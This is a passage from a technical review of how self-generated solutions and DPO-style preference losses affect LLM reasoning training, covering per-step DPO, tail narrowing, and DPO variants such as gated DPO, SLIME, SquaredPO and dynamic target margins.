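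They then ran one round of self-training. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they kept at most four correct ones, chosen to differ as much as possible. They trained a fresh copy of the pretrained DeepSeek-Math-7B on this collection. It performed as well as a model trained on twice as many problems with the solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini.

Even with only one self-written solution per problem, the model beat one trained on the same number of solutions from the stronger models by more than a point, so the advantage did not come only from having several solutions per problem. Setlur and colleagues attribute it to the self-written solutions being easier to learn. The pretrained model already gave solutions of this kind a higher probability, so fitting them required less memorisation.

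Next, they kept the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of self-written correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. The error fell at first, then levelled off or, on GSM8K, rose. The largest set had only about six solutions per problem with 8,000 problems and three with 16,000, fewer than the ten that ReST-EM allowed.

Setlur and colleagues blame flawed steps inside correct solutions. To build the larger sets, the team also dropped its limit of four solutions per problem. This probably let in more near-duplicates and more solutions to easy problems, which may have weakened the sets too.

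### Wrong steps in correct solutions

A spurious step is a wrong or irrelevant step in a solution that ends in the right answer. In one GSM8K problem, Betty has half the money she needs for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. The model correctly added the gifts to get $45. It then wrote that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, but never used that number. It halved 100 to get 50 and reached the right answer, 5.

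A program that compares only final answers accepts this solution despite its pointless doubling. The supervised loss then raises the probability of every step in the solution, given the text before that step. This makes the doubling more likely and also teaches the model to write the next, correct step after text that contains it. Imitation-learning researchers call this kind of mistaken association causal confusion. On a new problem, the model may write a similar step and fail to recover from it.

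Sampling more solutions to the same problems does not reduce the proportion with spurious steps, because the model still has the habit of writing them. If a fifth of its correct solutions contain a spurious step, a set of 10,000 has about 2,000 such solutions and a set of 50,000 has about 10,000. New problems, however, could show that these steps are useless.

To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues took wrong solutions, found the steps after which the model most often failed, and inserted those spurious steps at random points in correct solutions to the same problems. Every final answer was still right. A model trained on this data did worse than the model that had written the solutions, and it often produced more spurious steps.

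The experiment shows that bad steps can do harm even when every answer passes the check, but not that spurious steps occur naturally often enough to explain the levelling-off. The inserted steps also didn't belong to the solutions they interrupted, so they may have done more damage than the model's own spurious steps.

### Per-step DPO

Pairs for DPO can show which step went wrong if they end at that step. Setlur and colleagues used a method from *Self-Explore*, by Hwang and colleagues, which they call per-step DPO. It relies on two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $Q_i$ of a partial solution is the chance of reaching the right answer from there, and the advantage $A_i$ of a step is the change in that chance:

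$$Q_i=\Pr(\text{right answer}\mid x,\,y_{1:i}),\qquad A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ steps. To estimate $Q_i$, the model completes the solution from that point several times. Setlur and colleagues count a success if at least one of five completions is right. In this invented example, the third step of a wrong solution contains the fatal mistake:

| Text so far | One completion is right | At least one of five is right | Advantage of the last step |
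|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.50 | 0.97 | – |
| Steps 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Steps 1–2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Steps 1–3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The procedure is then:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to a problem.
2. Go through each solution step by step, completing it five times from every step.
3. Find the first step from which all five completions fail.
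4. Cut the solution off after that step and use it as the rejected response, with a correct solution as the chosen one.
5. Train on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

In the example, the rejected response consists of steps 1 to 3. Training excludes step 4, which may follow logically from the mistake. Cutting the response there should also weaken gradient entanglement, because it removes the words that the two responses share after the mistake.

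The estimates are noisy. In the example, all five completions after step 2 would fail 8% of the time, and the procedure would then cut the solution one step too early. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because five-step solutions need 200 completions per problem, on top of the samples for finding the wrong solutions.

### What the eightfold gain means

Per-step DPO gave lower error than supervised training or rejection fine-tuning at every dataset size, on both GSM8K and MATH. Setlur and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to using eight times as much synthetic data, compared with twice as much for rejection fine-tuning, so the wrong answers account for a factor of about four. Because error falls slowly with more data, accuracy improves less than these factors suggest. At the rates they measured, eight times the data lowers error by a relative 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.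 A relative reduction of 10% would take an error of 60% to 54%.

Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones at random did not improve on supervised training, even with $\beta$ tuned. Training on such a pair pushes up every step of the correct solution, including the spurious ones, and pushes down every step of the wrong one, including the valid ones. Per-step DPO raised the average value after each step throughout the solution, whereas standard DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps. Pairing the correct and wrong solutions whose texts differ most worked somewhat better than random pairing but not as well as per-step DPO.

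A further experiment on MATH also used rejected responses made by cutting off correct solutions after a low-value step. This lowered the error again at every dataset size. A step can therefore be a useful negative example even if its solution reached the right answer.

Their theory also allows a different reading of why wrong answers help. In the ideal version, the two responses in a pair share all their text up to some step and differ only in that step. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as maximising

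$$\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

averaged over samples from the supervised model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.3 has a weight of 20, and a step with an advantage of −0.3 has a weight of 0.05. All the weights are positive, so no term in this objective pushes a step down directly. Here the failed completions are useful as information about which steps matter. The practical version does push down the rejected response, including the good steps before the mistake.

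Wrong answers stop being informative once a model has memorised its training problems. Setlur and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 on an artificial task, finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Only the first move is difficult, because the model can copy the rest of the path from the input. Supervised training on 30,000 graphs led the model to memorise the first moves, which did not help on new graphs. Per-step DPO greatly reduced the test error when it started after 60 or 200 supervised steps. After 580 steps it did no better than more supervised training, because by then the model succeeded so reliably on the training graphs that the first move no longer stood out as critical. A model can memorise a smaller set of problems sooner, so wrong answers stop being informative earlier in training.

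### Hard problems drop out of the training set

How often a problem appears in the self-training data depends on how often the model solves it. With eight samples per problem and no limit on the number kept, the expected contributions are:

| Success rate per sample | Correct solutions from 8 samples | Chance of at least one in 8 | Chance of at least one in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | 100% | 100% |
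| 50% | 4.0 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 47% |

A problem with a 90% success rate supplies 18 times as many correct solutions as one with a 5% success rate. If training on this mixture improves the model mainly on easy problems, the next round's mixture is even more lopsided. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) call the gradual loss of rare, difficult examples "tail narrowing" in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*.

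In one comparison with the original MATH training set, the data that models wrote contained a smaller share of difficult problems, and its solutions were shorter and more predictable to a language model. This shows a bias towards easy material, but showing that the bias grows would require measurements from successive rounds of self-training.

Ding and colleagues' evidence that the bias limits performance comes from GSM8K, where they varied the number of samples per problem. With one or two samples, three of their four models performed worse than after ordinary training on the original solutions. With more samples, the models gained most in the first round of self-training and stopped improving after the third. When they added a reference solution for every problem the model had failed to solve, the results improved across models and numbers of samples. This supports their explanation, although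 the added solutions also gave the models outside information.

A second experiment avoided reference solutions. For problems with a success rate below 50%, the model simply took more samples. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and, in brackets, the share of training problems for which the model found a correct solution:

| Model | Original solutions only | 8 samples | Up to 64 samples | Up to 128 samples |
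|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.0% | 21.5% (52.6%) | 23.7% (77.1%) | 23.8% (80.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 25.2% (61.9%) | 28.2% (82.5%) | 28.3% (85.1%) |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3% | 36.9% (68.6%) | 38.2% (86.4%) | 37.6% (88.7%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.0% | 52.2% (79.8%) | 54.0% (91.5%) | 52.4% (92.2%) |

All four models did better with 64 samples than with eight. Increasing the number to 128 solved a few more problems but did not reliably raise accuracy.

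Ding and colleagues also tried giving the model hints on difficult problems. When shown the complete reference solution, the model solved nearly 100% of the training problems. Showing it only the first steps reduced this to between 82% and 94%, but led to higher accuracy with all four models. Llama3-8B, for example, reached 41.6% instead of 39.1%. The models tended to skip steps when they saw the complete solution, which made the extra training examples worse. Partial hints also needed far fewer samples than brute force. Llama3-8B needed 0.32 million with partial hints, compared with 1.26 million using brute force with up to 128 samples per problem. Better sampling can partly make up for a shortage of hard problems in the training data, but none of these remedies lowers the probability of a wrong answer.

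Tail narrowing is not inevitable either. After ReST-EM training, Singh and colleagues' model improved on problems of every difficulty, with the largest gains on those the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

### Five rounds with and without wrong answers

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, ICLR 2025) compared positive-only self-training with two alternatives. One used DPO on pairs of correct and wrong answers in every round, and the other alternated between supervised training and DPO. All three began with supervised training on the original solutions and ran for five rounds, with 50 samples per problem. Each round continued from the latest model, not the original one.

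Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or declined slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, positive-only training added 12.3 points for Llama2-7B, 7.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.7 for Llama3-8B. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with only 374 training problems, it added no more than 2.4 points for any model. DPO did little better, with a largest gain of 4.6 points. Wu and colleagues point to the models' lack of specialised training on code, though the small training set is another obvious possible cause.

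They then examined Mistral-7B more closely, with three measurements:

- **New abilities.** They collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first-round model did not, when each gave its single most likely answer. Given 64 samples per problem, the first-round model solved almost all of them. Later rounds had mostly made existing solutions more likely. The result means little for the commonsense test, where each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.
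- **Variety.** They measured the share of distinct word sequences, the differences in meaning between answers, and, for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three fell over the rounds, among correct and wrong answers alike, whichever training method they used. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning.
- **Transfer.** They tested the models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell under positive-only training and under the alternating method. It rose under DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

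Including wrong answers in the loss is not enough to keep solutions varied. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on wrong samples alone kept entropy high, but here DPO used wrong answers in every round after the first, and the range of solutions still shrank. A Llama-2-70B model trained with the alternating method also lost variety, although its accuracy on MATH problems improved.

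Wu and colleagues also observed that methods that included DPO gave the highest accuracy when more than half of the first-round model's samples were correct, while positive-only training did best when half or fewer were. They call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that a model with few correct answers may benefit more from reinforcing those than from contrasting them with its many errors.

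### Strong gains without wrong answers

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, report large improvements from a particularly simple version of positive-only training. In each round, the latest model wrote ten solutions to every training problem. They discarded the wrong ones and kept no more than one solution per problem. From these they drew 2,000 for GSM8K, trained for a single pass, and replaced the whole set in the next round. These are the results, in per cent, on 500 test questions:

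| Round | Gemma-2-2B, pass@1 | Gemma-2-2B, pass@20 | Gemma-2-9B, pass@1 | Gemma-2-9B, pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | – | – |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 78.6% to 91.5% after one round with 6,000 examples. Pass@20 never fell below its starting value in these runs, so there is no sign that the models lost the ability to solve problems. Costello and colleagues nevertheless interpret rising pass@1 with flat pass@20 as a form of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few likely outputs. They observed less varied answers but consider this acceptable in mathematics. The scores alone do not establish a collapse, since a model that solves the same problems more reliably would produce the same pattern.

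Some of the first-round gain may come from better formatting. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including its format, so training on accepted answers teaches the format as well as the mathematics. Filtering still mattered, as training on 2,000 unfiltered samples raised pass@1 only to 45.1% and lowered pass@20 to 71.6%.

Even in this favourable case, more self-written data did not always help. In a single round with Gemma-2-2B, pass@1 rose from 50.6% with 1,000 examples to 54.8% with 4,000, then dropped to 51.6% with 6,000. Training on 6,000 human-written solutions instead gave a lower pass@1, 44.0%, but a higher pass@20, 85.6% compared with 81.0% for the same number of self-written ones. On CodeContests, a harder programming set, the gains were small. The number of problems that the 2B model solved within 50 attempts, out of 140, rose from 8 to 13, then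 fell to 11 in the fourth round.

Costello and colleagues argue that explicit wrong answers are largely redundant. They assume that, at the step where a correct and a wrong solution differ, pushing the wrong token down has the same effect as pushing the correct one up. For the logits at a single position, this is exactly true only if the two tokens each have a probability of one half. If other tokens are possible, pushing the correct token up makes those others less likely, while pushing the wrong token down makes at least some of them more likely. Costello and colleagues also leave out the text after the mistake.

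### Training on unfiltered samples

*Online SFT for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) samples one solution per question from the current model and immediately trains on it without checking whether it is correct. This isn't strictly positive-only training, because it reinforces wrong answers too, but it is still relevant because its loss has no term that penalises sampled answers.

The method works by sampling at a lower temperature than the one used in the loss. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04 at temperature 0.6, the setting for the mathematical models. Training on those samples changes the logits in proportion to the differences, +0.13, −0.07 and −0.06, so the most likely token becomes even more likely. If both temperatures are the same, the differences and the average update are zero.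 Li and colleagues confirmed that training with equal temperatures brought no meaningful improvement.

They compared the method with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with sampling at temperature 1:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 41.5 | 65.4 | 81.8 |
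| GRPO | 33.5 | 43.1 | 51.1 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 86.2 |
| Online SFT | 36.0 | 44.1 | 50.4 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 85.2 |

Online SFT, which uses no reward, slightly outperformed GRPO at $k=1$ and $k=2$ but fell behind from $k=4$. It used one sample per question, while GRPO used eight. The untrained model looks especially weak at $k=1$ because it performs poorly at temperature 1, but Online SFT also beat the untrained model's best average pass@1 at any temperature.

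At $k=1024$, the untrained model solved more problems than the trained one on four of the six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The trained model still has the higher average, entirely because of two AIME competition sets of 30 problems each, where it solved three more problems on one and five more on the other.

Li and colleagues also give an example in which the margin grew even though training did not penalise the wrong answer. On one problem, the log-probability of a good opening fell from −53 to −62 and that of a poor opening from −55 to −108, so the gap widened from 2 to 46. Both openings became less likely, as often happens with DPO. One hand-picked problem cannot show how common this is, but it does prove that reinforcing a model's own samples does not always narrow the margin.

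### Conditions for success with correct answers alone

The successful runs drew fresh samples. Costello and colleagues replaced their training set every round, and Li and colleagues made only one pass through their questions, with new samples at every step. In the experiment where error levelled off, however, all 50,000 solutions came from one earlier version of the model. Fresh samples limit how long a model trains on any particular flaw, but they do not remove flaws that it keeps repeating.

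Both teams also prevented any one problem from dominating the training data. Keeping a single solution per problem rules out duplicates and gives an easy problem no more weight than a hard one the model has solved, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

Training also ran for only four rounds. Gemma-2-2B improved by 15.7 points in total, with 10.6 of them in the first round and only 0.7 in the fourth. Random loss of solutions builds up over rounds, so four rounds are a weak test of it.

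The case for these methods rests mainly on pass@1, which rewards a model for concentrating on its most reliable solution. The lost breadth may not matter to a developer who needs one good answer, but it matters more to one who plans to select the best of many samples or train the model further. Some problems still show up in ordinary test accuracy, as when GSM8K error rose in the fixed-problem experiment.

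The gain also depends on the starting model. The same recipe added 13 points to the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 2.6 to a one-billion-parameter Llama that started at 18.2%.

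## Methods that use wrong answers without losing the right ones

A wrong answer is useful in training only if penalising it does not also make right answers less likely. Some remedies have already come up: adding an NLL term, filtering pairs by CHES score, controlling the common-mode offset, cutting rejected solutions off at the fatal step (per-step DPO), and giving wrong samples extra weight in reinforcement learning. Other methods reduce the penalty on the rejected response, keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, change the loss's target margin, or change the training data.

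### Weakening the push against the rejected response

*Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a weight $w$, which shrinks as that response becomes improbable:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-w\,r^-]\big),\qquad w=\sigma(\alpha(s-\tau))$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities since the reference model. The quantity $s$ measures how probable the rejected response still is, using either the geometric mean of its token probabilities or their 10th percentile. With the default settings for the mean, $\tau=0.10$ and $\alpha=50$, the weight is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.50 when it is 0.10 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The method targets the squeezing effect, which is worst when training keeps pushing down text that is already unlikely.

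For the earlier pair with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, one step now gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C(4-5w),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C(5-9w)$$

The chosen response's probability rises if $w$ is below 0.8, and the rejected one's falls if $w$ is above 0.56. Below 0.25 the margin shrinks, because a nearly closed gate amounts to positive-only training. The gate also makes the gradient shrink more slowly. If the chosen response's log-probability has not moved and the rejected one's has fallen by 30 nats, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ has a gradient weight of 0.05, and adding the gate with $w=0.5$ raises it to 0.18.

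The main comparison used Pythia-410M and about 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. These are the changes in nats relative to the reference model:

| Training | Margin | Chosen responses and variants of them | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
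| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Fine-tuning on both responses beforehand, the remedy that Ren and Sutherland tried, did not stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely here. Gating did, and so did Cal-DPO, which has no gate. Cal-DPO adds terms that pull the chosen response's log-probability towards 5 nats above the reference model's and the rejected response's towards 5 nats below. IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, came close. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a smaller margin. A DPO run stopped at a margin of 8.5 nats would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

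The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a second series of runs with the same model, data and training budget, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 4.8 nats under DPO, compared with 11.9 in the first series, and rose by 3.5 with gating, compared with 1.2. The direction is more certain, because gating raised the log-probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models, of up to seven billion parameters, and two datasets. On LLaMA-7B, however, ordinary DPO had hardly lowered it.

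Evidence about answer quality is much more limited. On 30 prompts, two GPT judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, loss and type of gate. The judges chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer, and answers from both kinds of model often became repetitive. Gating adds less than 5% to training time, but the best threshold varies with the model and dataset.

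Yuan and colleagues propose changing the update itself. Their normalised preference optimisation divides each gradient by its length before subtracting, so a step on one pair gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\lVert g^+\rVert(1-\cos\varphi),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx -C\lVert g^-\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. In the running example the changes are +0.33C and −0.50C. Both approach zero as the responses become more alike, so the method learns most slowly from near-identical pairs. Nor does it control what one pair does to another. It also needs the length of both gradients for every pair, whereas ordinary training only needs their sum over a batch.

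Yuan and colleagues' sparse variant counts only the tokens that a learned mask marks as significant, and adds a penalty for each token the mask keeps. For the answers about 7 and 8 apples, an ideal mask would keep the two numbers and drop the shared words after them, which cause the entanglement. However, the mask is trained on the same loss as the model, so it could learn to keep tokens whose margin is easy to widen, whether or not they make the answer wrong. Yuan and colleagues proposed both variants without testing them.

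### Protecting the chosen response

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, replace the DPO loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_w\,\bar\ell^{\,+}+\lambda_l\,\operatorname*{mean}_{t}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t)-\delta\big)^{p}\Big]+\max(0,\,m_h-\bar m)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\bar m-m_s)\big)$$

The first term is an NLL loss, where $\bar\ell^{\,+}$ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token. The middle term penalises very improbable tokens in the rejected response. Its softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of $\max(0,z)$. With the default settings, the penalty before weighting is 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9, about 5 for one with probability 0.05, and 76 for one with probability 0.001. The last term widens the length-normalised margin $\bar m$ and, unlike the DPO loss, stops completely once the margin reaches $m_h$, which is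 1.5 nats per token.

They fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback and then ran one epoch of preference training on the rest. Each cell gives the score on MT-Bench, where a judge model marks answers from 1 to 10, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate:

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 / 7.5% | 4.92 / 11.1% | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.49 / 9.7% |
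| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 / 32.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.93 / 39.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 / 7.6% | 5.15 / 11.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score of the trained versions each time. On Arena-Hard, it scored within 1.4 points of DPO, and the margins of error are one to two points, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Most of the gain seems to come from the NLL term. Without it, SLIME's MT-Bench score on Gemma dropped from 6.15 to 5.21, about the same as DPO's. Without the penalty on rare rejected tokens, it dropped to 5.74. Afanasyev and Iov did not compare SLIME with DPO plus an NLL term, a comparison that would show what the rest of the loss adds. They infer from the benchmark scores that SimPO made the chosen responses less likely, but report no log-probabilities.

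SLIME's penalty on low-probability tokens could backfire in mathematics. As training lowers the probability of a wrong solution, the token that makes it wrong may be among the least probable, and the penalty would then raise that token's probability again. SLIME saves memory by not using a reference model, but it has seven settings to tune.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A general penalty of this kind is $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(\rho_y)$, where $\rho_y$ is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The usual KL penalty has $f(t)=t\log t$. For suitable choices of $f$, the derivation of DPO still works and gives

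$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho^+)-\beta f'(\rho^-)\big)$$

The problem with the KL penalty is that a dataset contains very few of the possible responses to a prompt. The loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset. If it covers only those, the model can move probability to other responses without being penalised. The penalty on a response in the dataset is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of its new probability to its original one. This is lowest at $t=1/e$, when the probability has dropped to about 37% of the original. The paper proves that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, an optimal model gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability.

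The paper's remedy is a function whose minimum is at $t=1$ or above. It tests SquaredPO, which uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, so $f'(t)=\log t/t$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the best response outside the dataset has a reward 1 higher than the chosen response's. At the optimum, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 11 nats with the KL penalty and by 1.7 with SquaredPO. The paper accordingly describes its condition as necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement.

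SquaredPO also limits how much the model can learn. Since $\log t/t$ peaks at $t=e$, the loss stops improving once the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by one nat. If the chosen response's log-probability has not changed, the gradient at $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the experiments, is almost zero by the time the rejected response's has fallen by six nats. DPO's gradient would persist for hundreds of nats.

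This fits the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries. After one, two and four epochs, SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model was 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%, while DPO's was 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from over-training but hardly improved on the starting model. The chosen responses still lost probability, though much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4% kept falling in every later epoch, compared with nearly all under DPO. The DPO run's drift penalty was very weak compared with the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and a larger value might have avoided some of the decline. SquaredPO needs no additional settings.

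### Demanding a particular margin

SimPO subtracts a fixed target $\gamma$ from the scaled length-normalised margin, giving the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar m-\gamma)$. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\bar m)\left[\frac{g^+}{|y^+|}-\frac{g^-}{|y^-|}\right]$$

The target margin affects only the weight that scales SimPO's gradient. It makes the push stronger and longer-lasting but does not change its direction, so it cannot turn a fall in the chosen response's likelihood into a rise. The loss doesn't depend on absolute likelihood either. A model with per-token log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5 for the two responses has the same SimPO loss as one with −3 and −4, whatever the target. Training continues to widen the margin after it reaches the target, because the weight is still one half at that point.

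Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR with several losses. Under SimPO with a target margin of 0.5, the average log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. They also fell under IPO, whose squared loss, unlike SimPO's, is minimised at a finite margin. Under CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which all include an NLL term, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose.

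Unlike the target, dividing by length changes the direction of the update. If the rejected response is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, the chosen gradient gets 1.5 times the weight of the rejected one. In the running example, that is enough to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A shorter rejected response has the opposite effect.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own target margin. They set a higher target for pairs that the model already separates widely and a lower one for pairs with a small margin, on the assumption that many of these are ambiguous or mislabelled. A regularising term stops the targets from falling to minus infinity. Sun and colleagues call such a fall "margin collapse", which is another meaning of the term.

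They trained four instruction-tuned models on pairs of the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, labelled by a reward model. The table gives the average of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one from Arena-Hard, in per cent:

| Model | CPO | DPO | DPO, dynamic target | SimPO | SimPO, dynamic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.7 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
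| Gemma-2-9B | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

Dynamic targets improved both losses on every model, using less than 1% more GPU time and adding one setting. The improvement may not come from protection against wrong labels. When Sun and colleagues flipped some of the labels for Mistral, the gain over SimPO fell from 2.1 points to 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. If the method worked mainly by discounting wrong labels, the gain should have grown as they became more common.

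The CPO column is a reason not to treat the chosen response's likelihood as the goal. CPO raised that likelihood in the TL;DR runs, but here it did worse than DPO on three of the four models. CPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model, so the NLL term may not be the cause.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set the target from annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer one response. They also divide by a scale $q(x)$ for how uncertain the comparisons on a prompt are:

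$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta m-c\,k}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the rated strength, $c$ is a constant, and the scale $q$ lies between 0.5 and 2. With $\beta=0.1$ and $ck=1$, the target margin is 10 nats for any $q$, and a larger $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to departures from that margin. In an alternative version, $q$ divides only $\beta m$, so the target margin for the same pair is 20 nats when $q$ is 2.

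Most of the work is in learning the scale. Khorasani and colleagues train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each model to score the pairs it has not seen. A small network then learns to predict $q$ from features of the prompt. Most prompts have only one pair, which is not enough to separate the scale from the difference in reward, so the network has to pool information across prompts. They caution that the result may reflect the auxiliary models' errors as well as uncertainty among annotators.

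Their best results come from a length-normalised version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Scored by a reward model, it had tie-adjusted win rates of 68.0% and 65.3% over a matching DPO model, on sets of 400 and 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. These comparisons combine the effects of strength ratings, prompt scales and length normalisation. Before the final model starts training, the five auxiliary models together process four times as much data as a single DPO run.

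### Choosing the pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Kim and colleagues show that multiplying the probabilities of all these responses to a prompt by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. A model can therefore halve them all and move the freed probability to any other responses. The loss does not directly raise the probability of good responses missing from the dataset, or lower the probability of bad ones that gain the freed probability.

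Sampling new pairs in every round can correct this. Responses that have gained probability turn up more often among the new samples, and a judge can mark the bad ones as rejected. Kim and colleagues recommend such online training, along with more high-quality responses in the data. They prove that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the current model predicts. The change is proportional to that difference and to how often the response appears, so frequent good responses give a stronger signal.

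The theorem treats each response as independent of the others. Under this assumption, a response that won its only comparison should always become more probable, but in the paper's experiment on a full set of pairs, many such responses became less probable. The theorem is a reason to include good responses, but it does not guarantee that entanglement won't make them less probable.

Pang and colleagues' results support sampling fresh pairs, since a second round of sampling helped more than extra data in the first. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment doesn't contradict this, because they sampled their on-policy pairs only once, before training. But fresh pairs did not keep solutions varied in Wu and colleagues' five rounds of DPO. The method also takes a lot of sampling and checking, about 225,000 solutions per round at Pang and colleagues' sampling rate.

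### Learning from failed attempts without a preference loss

A model that repairs software may take dozens of steps, and one bad step can spoil an attempt that is otherwise sound. Rejection fine-tuning throws the whole attempt away. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps it and masks the bad steps:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t c_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $c_t$ is 0 for tokens in a bad step and 1 for all others. If the masked step stays in the text before the later ones, the model practises continuing after a mistake without practising the mistake itself.

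Masking never penalises any text, so it cannot make a correct answer less likely. For the same reason, it does not stop bad steps from becoming more likely along with the good steps they resemble. It also depends on reliable judgement of each step, because training reinforces any error left unmasked.

Trajectory fusion, another method from 2026, combines wrong and correct attempts in one training example so that the model can learn to recover from an error. Training on these examples also makes the error more likely, unless the loss leaves out the wrong part.

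### What the methods have been shown to prevent

A dash marks a combination that none of the experiments described so far has tested:

| Method | Chosen response loses probability | Other text gains or loses too much | Quality drops in long runs | Solutions become less varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DPO | Prevented in eight settings | Much reduced in one model | – | – |
| Normalised or sparse updates | – | – | – | – |
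| SLIME | – | – | – | – |
| SquaredPO | Reduced | – | Prevented for four epochs in one model | – |
| Fixed target (SimPO) | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | – |
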